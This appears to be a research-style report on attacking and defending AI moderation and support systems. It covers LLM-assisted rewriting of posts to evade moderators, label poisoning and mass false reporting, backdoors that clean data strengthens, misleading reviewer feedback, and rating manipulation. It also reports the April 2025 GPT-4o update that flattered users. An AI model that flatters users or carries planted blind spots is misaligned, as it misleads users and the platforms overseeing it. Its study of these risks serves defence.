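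The result depends much more on which model does the rewriting. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, partly because it rarely refused to help. When Qwen3-32B did the rewriting instead, the evasion rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely above the rate at which Gemini missed posts that had not been rewritten. With GPT-5.5 it was 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave warnings or produced harmless text. An author therefore needs a capable and compliant model, or the skill to do the rewriting personally. Since DeepSeek's model is openly available, refusals by other developers' models only partly limit the attack.

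Two features of the test favoured the attacker. The attacking software received the moderator's reasons for each decision, while authors usually learn much less from a platform's removal notice. The moderators were also instructed to avoid removing legitimate posts, and for diverted advertising they had to approve a post when the evidence was insufficient. Real platforms need some caution, but the benchmark does not measure false positives, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test covers only Chinese, and Jian and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other languages.

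Some of the rewrites evaded models that the software had not tested them against. Among the three strongest moderators, rewrites made against one evaded another 49–55% of the time. If a platform removed a post whenever either of two such models flagged it, it would miss at most about half of these rewrites instead of about three quarters. It would also remove every acceptable post that either model wrongly flagged, and authors could start revising their posts to evade both models.

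### Why adaptive tests give worse results

A fixed test gives every moderator the same posts regardless of its decisions. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries different versions and keeps what works. Moderators do worse on adaptive tests because the attacker searches for their weak points, while a fixed test covers only the weak points its writers happened to include. In EvoHarmBench, evasion rose fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off, so the attacker did not need a long search.

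Developers can also improve a fixed score by training on similar material. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, combined ten human-labelled datasets into one benchmark and reported macro F1 scores. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of violations that the system catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The macro version averages the scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" classes. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74, while the researchers' own model, trained on another part of the same collection, scored 0.89. On a separate set of artificial hate speech, existing moderators had averaged 0.92. These differences arose even though nobody was trying to evade the systems. An author who rewrites a post to evade them moves it further from the examples the systems were trained on.

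In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can search more efficiently by inspecting its internal numbers. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports success rates of 33% to 69% for such attacks on four small toxicity classifiers. It also reports that accuracy fell from 78–86% to nearly zero, but that comparison is misleading because the near-zero scores appear to cover only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

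In the same paper, Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested a repair that requires no retraining. A model's attention heads determine which parts of a text influence one another, and they switched off the heads that contributed most to the errors. Switching off a single head raised one classifier's accuracy on attacked texts by 70 percentage points. According to the abstract, accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points, but the detailed results show a drop of 11.6 points for this classifier, because it also used that head for normal decisions. That loss would be hard to justify on a platform where most posts are not attacks.

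The benefit was also uneven. For another classifier, switching off two heads restored 90 points of accuracy on attacked texts about Hindus and 50 on those about Black people. The researchers measured these gains on texts made to fool the unrepaired models. An attacker could search for new weaknesses in the repaired models, so the defence still needs to be tested against attacks that adapt to it.

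### Rules given to the model as a prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) favors putting the moderation policy in the model's prompt, with or without examples of violating and acceptable posts, largely because staff can update it quickly, which matters against evasion. If staff notice a new way of advertising stolen accounts, for example, they could add it to the prompt that day. To retrain a model, they would first have to collect and label enough examples.

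*Policy-as-Prompt* also acknowledges that a model's decisions can change with the structure and formatting of the prompt. Two versions of a rule that mean the same to the policy staff may therefore have different effects, and someone who tidies up the wording could unintentionally change which posts stay online.

In a July 2026 critique, Neumann and colleagues call the method "not stable enough" on its own, citing prompt injection, other known forms of evasion, and the layers of instructions above the platform's own. They also question its speed, because a responsible platform would draft a new rule with several kinds of specialist, then evaluate and test it before using it. They recommend sensitivity analyses, which measure how much decisions change when the prompt changes.

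Their paper is a short argument based on earlier research, with no experiment of its own. EvoHarmBench supplies some of the missing evidence, because its moderators worked from written rules in a prompt and often failed. But the small models with additional training on labelled posts failed about as often as those without it. The results are a good reason not to rely on a prompt alone, but they give little reason to think that ordinary training would solve the problem.

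Neumann and colleagues also describe a conflict between security and accountability. Some moderators may want to keep their prompts secret so that people can't easily get around them, but users would then find it harder to know which rule they had broken or to challenge a decision. Secrecy probably gives little protection, since Yang and colleagues' attack needed only the system's verdicts. Neumann and colleagues want language models to assist people who can be held accountable for a decision, not replace them. Human review would help with visually disguised posts, which people can often read, but only if the posts reach a person.

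### From error rates to numbers of posts

A moderator can have low error rates and still remove more acceptable posts than violating ones, because most posts break no rule. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, 1% of which violate its rules, and its moderator removes 95% of violating posts and 1% of acceptable ones. It would remove 9,500 of the 10,000 violating posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 acceptable posts.

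If users disguise 2,000 of 10,000 violations and the moderator catches only 20% of those, it catches 400 disguised posts and 7,600 of the other 8,000, for a total of 8,000.

| | No violations disguised | A fifth of violations disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 49% | 45% |

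The number of missed violations quadruples, but precision falls by only four percentage points, which a company tracking precision might mistake for normal variation. To estimate the number of missed violations, the company would need people to review a random sample of the posts that stayed online.

If the platform made the moderator stricter by lowering its threshold until the false positive rate reached 2%, it would remove another 9,900 acceptable posts. Even if this caught all 1,600 of the disguised violations it had been missing, the platform would remove about six acceptable posts for each extra violation caught.

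The 1% false positive rate is an assumption, and Meta's published precision of just over 90% implies a lower rate. To reach 90% precision in the undisguised example, the moderator could wrongly remove at most about 1,060 posts, a false positive rate of roughly 0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. With hundreds of billions of items, even 0.01% would be tens of millions of wrongful removals.

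### Meta's claims and the independent tests

Meta's claims for its new systems, announced in March 2026, and evasion rates of 80% could both be correct, because they measure different things. Meta says the systems can adapt to changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, and that they suit subjects such as drug sales and scams, where people constantly change tactics. Adaptive tests are meant to reproduce these conditions. Meta also reports that one system reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

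Meta mostly compares its systems with human reviewers and does not publish what share of violations either missed. Harrison Dupré reported that the systems found 10% more violations than people did, which could mean they found most violations or only a minority. If people had found 80 of every 100 violations, the systems would have found 88, but if people had found 30, the systems would have found only 33 and left two thirds online.

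The independent tests, by contrast, measure how often moderators fail on disguised posts, but not what share of a platform's posts are disguised. In the worked example, the moderator misses 80% of disguised violations but only 20% of all violations. If users disguised only one violation in a hundred, missing 80% of those would hardly change the overall miss rate.

The two independent studies also did not test Meta's current production systems. Llama Guard 3 comes from Meta, but it is an open model for checking conversations with chatbots. Both studies gave the moderator only the text of a post, while Meta can also use information about the account. Meta's own examples include a fake shop that its AI detected from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Disguising the text would not hide the prices or the address.

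Meta's comparison of the model with experienced reviewers before deployment could reveal visual evasion if the test sample contains such posts, because a reviewer may see what the model missed. It would not reveal disguises that also mislead the reviewer. Meta says it continues to check accuracy after deployment, but it has not published an adaptive test in which outsiders rewrite posts until the system allows them. Such a test, reported with false positives on ordinary posts, would allow a direct comparison.

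### Getting acceptable posts removed

Some attackers want the moderator to remove a post that breaks no rule, perhaps to silence a critic or a competitor. Published evidence for this is thinner and comes mostly from studies of chatbot safety filters, which check users' requests before the chatbot answers.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that a short, harmless-looking piece of text could make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of acceptable requests. The attack requires white-box access to the filter, which is realistic because anyone can download Llama Guard. But the attacker must also insert the text into the victim's requests, for example by compromising the software that sends them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ChatGPT model on 20 corrupted examples, and it then refused 78% of acceptable requests.

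The first result does not transfer directly to social media, because an attacker normally can't write inside someone else's post. It is more relevant when a moderator judges a post together with text from other people, such as replies. A platform can reduce the risk from such text by checking whether the post would still break a rule without it. This may make moderation less accurate, since replies can help a moderator tell a joke between friends from a threat.

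Small changes can also cause false positives in moderation classifiers. In one of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's examples, a complaint about the US immigration system went from "non-toxic" to "toxic" after a trivial change in wording that didn't alter its meaning. Dependence on surface details can cause both false positives and missed violations, so a company that tests only for missed violations will overlook the false positives.

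Real platforms do remove content wrongly, but attackers are not necessarily the cause. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported that Meta had restricted content from Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its own systems. Political opponents have a motive to get such posts removed, but Wallace does not report evidence that anybody provoked these errors.

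An attacker may be able to corrupt a moderation model through false reports, without manipulating how it interprets a post. Any user can report an acceptable post as a violation, and if a reviewer wrongly agrees, the decision may become a label in the next model's training data.

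## Corrupted labels in moderation training data

A moderation model learns from its labels whether or not they are correct. If an attacker corrupts enough of them, the model will approve prohibited posts without the attacker having to disguise them.

### Where labels come from

Meta says it trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make, not only on appeals. According to Android Authority, Reddit's harassment filter is a large language model that learns from moderators' actions and from content that Reddit's enforcement teams and internal tools have removed. Some of its training examples therefore reflect decisions made by other software.

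| Source of labels | Who could corrupt them | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewers | An employee with a grudge, a political motive or a bribe | Named accounts and checks by colleagues |
| Contractors and crowd workers | Individual workers, or a supplier that cuts corners | Several people label the same post |
| Volunteer moderators | A group that controls a community | Comparison with similar communities |
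| User reports | Any user, including organised groups | A reviewer confirms the report before it becomes a label |
| Appeals | Users who mislead whoever decides the appeal | A different reviewer decides |
| Other models | Anyone who can mislead the labelling model | People check a sample |
| Posts that nobody removed | Anyone whose post got past moderation | The company does not count unreviewed posts as acceptable |

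User reports are the easiest source of labels for attackers to reach, but most may be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that posts reported by Yahoo Answers users very likely broke the rules. Staff checked each report before deleting anything, and users faced no penalty for false reports.

Honest reports can still be unrepresentative, because they cover only what people choose to report. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) warns that victims' reports of child sexual abuse will almost certainly produce highly biased data, and that the bias will carry over into the labels and the model.

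### Disagreement, carelessness and deliberate flipping

A label that differs from the majority isn't necessarily wrong. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) describes a public collection of 1.8 million comments that includes the fraction of up to ten annotators who called each comment toxic. If six call a joke toxic and four don't, the four may understand the joke or the rule differently. A company can respond to honest disagreement by writing a clearer rule or by keeping the split to show that the case is close.

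Careless crowd workers can corrupt labels by answering without reading the posts. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used paid crowd workers to label Reddit posts by their stance on Brexit, and agreement in the first two batches was well below what the researchers expected. Several prolific workers had been answering at random or by a fixed rule. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the other seven people who had labelled the same post. They removed anyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time and had the affected posts relabelled.

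A reviewer who mislabels some posts on purpose may label the rest carefully. If a reviewer labels 10,000 posts and deliberately mislabels 200 about one company, their overall agreement with colleagues falls by at most two percentage points. That looks like normal variation, so a check that catches careless reviewers would miss it.

### How wrong labels move a decision

A standard formula describes what a model learns from wrong labels. For posts of a given kind, let η be the true probability that a post is violating. Let *a* be the share of violating labels that somebody has changed to acceptable, and *b* the share of acceptable labels changed to violating. The probability that a post carries the label "violating" is then:

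observed probability = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η)

The term (1 − a)η comes from violating posts that kept their label, and b(1 − η) comes from acceptable posts falsely labeled as violating. A model that learned perfectly from these labels would learn the observed probability instead of η.

If both kinds of error are equally common, at a rate *r*, the formula can be rearranged:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2r)(η − ½)

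When *r* is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so the observed probability is above 50% exactly when η is. A platform that removes posts above 50% would therefore make the same decisions as before, if it has enough data for the model to learn the probabilities well.

One-sided errors change the decisions. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0, a post with a true probability of 0.60 has an observed probability of 0.8 × 0.60, or 0.48, and stays online. Every post with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.625 also stays online.

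Even balanced errors can disrupt a platform that uses other thresholds. When *r* is 0.2, the observed probability ranges only from 0.2 to 0.8. If the platform automatically removes posts above 0.9 and approves those below 0.2, it would have to send every post to a human reviewer. The extra reviews would be expensive, but the company would notice the problem at once.

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every post it is applied to. Honest and careless errors may come close to meeting this assumption, but an attacker would concentrate on one topic. Across the whole dataset, *a* might be 1%, but within that topic it might be 60%. The company has to apply the formula to that topic separately to see the effect.

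A company that knew both rates could correct for the corrupted labels by calculating η = (observed probability − b) ÷ (1 − a − b), provided *a* and *b* add up to less than one. To estimate the rates, it needs some labels it can trust.

### Experiments on other kinds of model

Most experiments on label flipping use images or artificial data, so they provide only indirect evidence about moderation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 pictures from each set. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for logistic regression and 5 for a linear support vector machine, but by less than 1 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

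Those losses are small for so many wrong labels, partly because the errors were random, with no consistent direction. Deliberately chosen errors can do more harm. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that changing a selected 5% of labels can lower accuracy or make training unstable. But that attack uses information about how the model is changing during training, which a user who files false reports wouldn't have.

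In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested the effect of label errors concentrated in a rare class. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in the training data for a model that identified vehicles from street recordings. These were 0.5% of all labels but about a quarter of the trucks. The retrained model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Dahme's figures are not quite consistent. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, and Dahme reports that the clean model misclassified about none of them as cars. Misclassifying nearly all of them should therefore have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, unless the clean model already misclassified many trucks as something else or the new model was more accurate on other classes. The underlying point is still correct. If a class makes up 2.7% of the test data, getting every example of it wrong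 can lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. For a moderation topic that makes up 0.5% of posts, the limit is 0.5 points.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested a task closer to moderation, in which language models had to decide which items needed attention. They trained two small models to classify invented computer security alerts as malicious or benign. They added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert about Alice in a separate test. After training on clean data only, Llama 3.1 had dismissed 20% of these alerts and Qwen3 71%, so Qwen3 was already poor at this task.

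The poisoned models may have called every alert benign, rather than acquiring the hidden blind spot for one user that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe. Both models scored 82.7% on the general test, and Qwen3 had scored 17.3% before any training. The two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the poisoned models did this and Qwen3 had at first called every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models missed malicious alerts about other users, which would show whether the blind spot was limited to one user. Anyone with a clean model for comparison could also have seen the drop in accuracy, since clean training had produced 96% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3.

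Attackers could also make a model's errors depend on how a text is written. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained models on data that included a few prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic replies, then measured the toxicity of the models' replies to prompts in that dialect and in Standard American English. In the larger of their two main models, 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones raised the toxicity score from 5 to 35 for the dialect and from 1 to 4 for standard English.

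Their results were very uneven. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the same model scored only 2 for the dialect, while the smaller model scored 66. This doesn't support their conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. Abbas and colleagues also did not test moderation, since their models wrote replies instead of judging posts. Still, the study gives platforms a reason to check error rates by dialect, because a moderation model that learned a similar association might remove harmless posts by speakers of that dialect.

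### Tests on moderation models

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) is one of a few more direct tests. Its poisoned data included toxicity-labelling tasks. As Abbas and colleagues summarize it, about 100 poisoned examples spread over many tasks made a model fail consistently on text containing a chosen phrase.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting 1% of the training data for Llama Guard 4 could make it block up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 checks requests to chatbots, not social media posts, but it is a current type of safety model. The 1% is also far less than the share of wrong labels that Khan and Abusaqer needed to do modest damage to their digit classifiers.

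Reviewers can also corrupt a label by arguing with a model. On some platforms a model gives a first verdict, a reviewer comments, and the model decides again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, gave several language models false reviewer feedback on hate speech decisions. The table shows accuracy on one of their two datasets.

| Model | Before feedback | After simple false disagreement | After the most damaging feedback |
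|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 22% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were about equally accurate at first, so initial accuracy did not predict how well they would resist misleading feedback. Most models were easier to turn against harmless posts than in favour of hateful ones, although Llama 3.1 showed the opposite tendency. Asking GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B neutrally to reconsider did not restore their original accuracy. Warnings about misleading feedback and prompts that asked for explicit reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

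The reviewers' feedback changed individual verdicts without retraining the models, but it would corrupt the training labels if the platform saved the revised verdicts as training examples. A platform can't tell its model to ignore reviewers, because honest feedback corrects real mistakes. It could instead keep the original verdict and send disagreements to another person who hasn't seen the reviewer's argument.

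### Mass reporting against Gmail

The clearest public evidence that people attempt label corruption on a large scale comes from Google. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the formula, the spammers were trying to raise *a*, the share of violating labels changed to acceptable.

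Bursztein doesn't say whether any of these attempts worked, and Gmail's filter was not an LLM moderator. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research in which relabeling a small share of spam as legitimate significantly reduced detection. The spammers also needed no access to Google's systems beyond a button available to every user.

Google's first recommendation is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. If 100 accounts each file 1,000 false reports, they contribute 100,000 labels. A limit of ten per account would reduce that to 1,000, and the group would need 10,000 accounts to regain its original influence. Bursztein notes that criminals buy and sell accounts, so a limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

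Bursztein also describes people who falsely report legitimate content, for example to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He advises companies never to let reports trigger a penalty directly. A company should first assess whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. It also shouldn't assume that whoever appears to benefit from fake activity is responsible for it, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get them punished.

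People had recognized the risk to moderation models by 2017. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), users of the forum 4chan launched "Operation Google" in 2016, replacing slurs with the names of technology companies to corrupt models such as Google's Perspective. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) warned that if Perspective learned from users' feedback on its scores, an attacker could teach it to give low scores to chosen phrases. Neither source establishes that anyone succeeded in corrupting a model.

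### Finding 2,000 wrong labels in a million

A company may check its labels by having trusted staff review a random sample. If a share *p* of labels is wrong, the probability that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong label is:

probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of 149 posts has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Suppose an attacker corrupts 2,000 labels within a topic of 5,000 posts, in a dataset of a million. Only 0.2% of all the labels are then wrong, and the chance that the sample includes one falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁴⁹, or about 26%. A company would have to check 1,497 posts to raise it to 95%.

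Within the topic, 40% of the labels are wrong. A reviewer who checked ten of the topic's labels at random would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of finding at least one error.

Finding one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, because every large dataset contains some mistakes. If 3% of all labels are wrong for ordinary reasons, the sample of 149 will contain four or five such errors on average, and the attack will add about a third of an error. The company therefore needs to find topics with unusually many errors.

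Suppose the million posts fall into 200 topics of equal size. The company checks ten posts in each, 2,000 in all, and investigates any topic with three or more wrong labels. It would catch the corrupted topic about 83% of the time and expect fewer than one false alarm among the other 199. If the company instead drew 2,000 posts at random from the whole dataset and did not sort the errors by topic, the attack would add only about four errors to the 60 ordinary ones.

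This works only if the company's topics resemble the attacker's target. For example, an attacker might target posts that mention one small business, and those posts could be spread over many topics. The company can also group labels by reviewer, reporting account, language and date, since corrupted labels that are scattered across topics may still be concentrated in one of these. The checkers must also apply the rule correctly. If they share the original reviewers' misunderstanding, they will confirm the wrong labels.

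### Screening people and screening labels

Automatic screening can examine far more labels than people can, but it may remove the wrong ones. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested methods that score annotators by their labelling behaviour and discard those with the lowest scores. They used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. One contained judgments of harmful language from 123 people, 19 of them spammers.

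The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way. Beyond that, every method they tested moved the average labels further from those of the honest annotators. In moderation, these methods could discard reviewers who understand a minority dialect and keep a spammer who always answers "acceptable".

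Other methods screen the labels themselves. One flags an example if its label differs from those of the most similar examples. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested this method against an attack that changed 3% of the labels on a set of photographs. The attack created a backdoor, meaning that the trained model gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contained a particular pattern, called a trigger.

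How well the check worked depended heavily on how the software measured similarity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.55 when Dey and Islam used a model trained on the corrupted labels and 0.97 when they used a public image model not trained on those labels. A model trained on wrong labels is poor at finding mislabelled pictures because it has learned to treat them as normal members of their false class.

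A platform could apply this by measuring how similar posts are, using a language model that hasn't been trained on the platform's moderation decisions. This may be harder with posts than with photographs, because two nearly identical sentences can differ in whether they break a rule.

Dey and Islam also retrained the model after each kind of screening, and screening with a better detection score did not always produce a safer model. On one pair of classes, their preferred method deleted 6% of the training data, while an established defence deleted 20%, yet their method left the model more accurate and less vulnerable. Only 3% of the labels were wrong, however, so at least about half of what their method deleted must have been correctly labelled. On three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived. An attacker who knew the method could also get past it more easily than past some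 weaker methods.

### Repeated labelling and trusted tests

Repeated labelling works well against independent mistakes. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if one of the three deliberately gives the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time. This is worse than relying on one honest reviewer. If two of the three collude, they can choose the label every time.

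A company should therefore assign reviewers at random and keep them from choosing which posts they label. It also helps to draw reviewers from different suppliers or communities, because reports from accounts that one person controls are not independent.

Google also checks the finished model. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of carefully chosen attacks and normal content, which a new model must classify correctly before launch. He also recommends running the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic to see which decisions change. If the new model starts approving most posts on one topic, the comparison may reveal this even when the golden dataset contains no posts on that topic.

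Meta's accuracy checks before and after deployment would catch a corrupted topic only if the company measures accuracy separately for each topic. In a random test set of 10,000 posts from the earlier example, about 50 would concern the corrupted topic. If the model got all 50 wrong, its accuracy on that topic would be zero, but its overall accuracy would fall by half a percentage point.

The labels in the test set also need protection. If they come from the same reviewers or user reports as the training labels, a corrupted model may pass because the test labels contain the same errors. Dahme recommends cryptographic signatures, which would show whether somebody had changed a label after it was recorded, but not whether the reviewer had entered a false one.

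### Why adding clean data may not help

A company that suspects some labels are corrupt can add many correctly labelled examples to outweigh the bad ones. This can work, but it can also make a backdoor stronger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and mislabelled them as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier mistook 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch for 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this error rate rose to 60.5%. For new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch, it was at most 0.3%.

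In the original data, every 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the classifier could link the label to the shapes of those digits instead of the patch. Adding thousands of clean, correctly labelled 0s to 4s removed this ambiguity. Only the patch could then explain the wrong labels, and the classifier also linked it to the label 7 on other digits. When the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s were added instead, the error rate fell to 6.2%, so the extra data had to resemble the mislabelled examples.

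The classifier almost always mistook patched digits from 0 to 4 for 7s, with or without the clean data. Adding the clean data spread the error to digits that nobody had mislabelled.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect alone, but with 100,000 clean ones the model showed the unwanted behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. They suggest a simple formula for the strength of the effect, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *p* poisoned and *m* clean examples, it is:

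L = 1 ÷ (1 + s/p + s/(t + qm))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *t* and *s* measure how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If *t* = 50 and *s* = 1,500 (illustrative values), then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

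Clarke and colleagues treat this as a simplified hypothesis, and moderation models may not behave the same way. They built the poisoned data themselves, used small models, and did not test a moderation system. The effect required enough poisoned examples and a trigger that appeared only in them. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data left a backdoor unchanged or weakened it.

The finding undermines one common-sense safety check. A company might train a test model on a suspicious batch of labels, see nothing wrong, and add the batch to its main dataset. The batch could still create a backdoor there, because the main dataset supplies the clean examples. The company should also test the model trained on the combined dataset.

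If it finds the wrong labels, correcting or deleting them is safer than diluting them. If it can't find them all but knows what they have in common, it could add correctly labelled examples that share that feature. In the formula, these would increase *s* and weaken the backdoor, although this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

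## Manipulated ratings and stored experience in support assistants

A rating of a support agent's answer works much like a label, but it records whether the customer liked the answer rather than whether it was right. A customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably press thumbs-up. If the company trains its agent on that rating, or stores the case as an example to follow, later customers may get undeserved refunds too.

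### How a thumbs-up changes the model

When a customer rates a reply, the company can save the conversation, the reply and the rating. With enough of these records, it can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how customers would rate other replies. The assistant then writes several replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this process for ChatGPT, with scores from several sources.

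If customers choose between two replies instead, the reward model usually gives the replies scores *a* and *b* and applies the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a customer prefers the first reply = 1 ÷ (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

A reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater will prefer one reply to the other. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, so a false choice raises the score of the worse reply and of similar replies. Some companies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant from the pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

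All customers talk to the same model, so one person's ratings can change the answers everyone gets. The effect should be tiny on topics that many customers rate. But if only 40 other customers have rated replies about gift card refunds, a person with 20 accounts can supply a third of the ratings on that topic.

The effect also depends on how much weight the company gives to ratings. Suppose a reply that follows the refund policy scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for predicted thumbs-up, while a reply granting an unjustified refund scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the company multiplies the thumbs-up score by 0.2 and adds it to the correctness score, the reply that follows policy totals 0.86 and the unjustified refund totals 0.68. The unjustified refund gets the higher total once the weight exceeds 0.5.

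### Honest users who reward flattery

User ratings can make a model behave worse even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

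OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company launched it. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and changed the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

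Support agents face a similar problem if customers rate justified refusals poorly. Limiting each customer's influence wouldn't help, since the bias comes from thousands of people who each rate once.

Other raters give insincere ratings for their own benefit, without meaning to do damage. A customer might mark down every refusal in the hope of a more generous agent next time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how a company combines their answers. It proposes voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, and feedback forms that collect more than a simple preference, but gives no test results for either.

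### One malicious user in an experiment

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a malicious user could change a model through ratings alone. The user could write messages and rate the replies, but not edit the replies or the training data. The researchers trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which simulated the malicious user's feedback.

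Researchers tried to make a language model treat invented creatures as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skipped a standard security check. They then tested it with two-option and open-ended questions.

| Target | Bad option chosen, before | Bad option chosen, after | Effect on open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | None at this volume |
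| False financial news | 34% | 81% | None at this volume |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% of answers insecure |

The table shows how much the result depends on the form of the question. A model that picks a false statement from two options may still answer correctly when a customer asks an open question. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers to only 16% of open questions. When the researchers wrote 200 false examples directly into the training data, the figure was 93%. Preventing users from writing directly into the training data therefore protects the model a good deal.

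The result for insecure code is more worrying for customer service. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to teach it a new fact. A support agent already knows how to offer a refund, so ratings might make it offer refunds more often, though the study did not test this.

Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share. If so, having more customers would not make a company much safer, but 10,000 ratings is a small sample for a large provider, so the finding may not hold at that scale.

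The researchers also repeated the attack on invented creatures with DPO and called the effect comparable, but their figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones are much lower than 51% or 65%. The training method may therefore matter more than the paper suggests.

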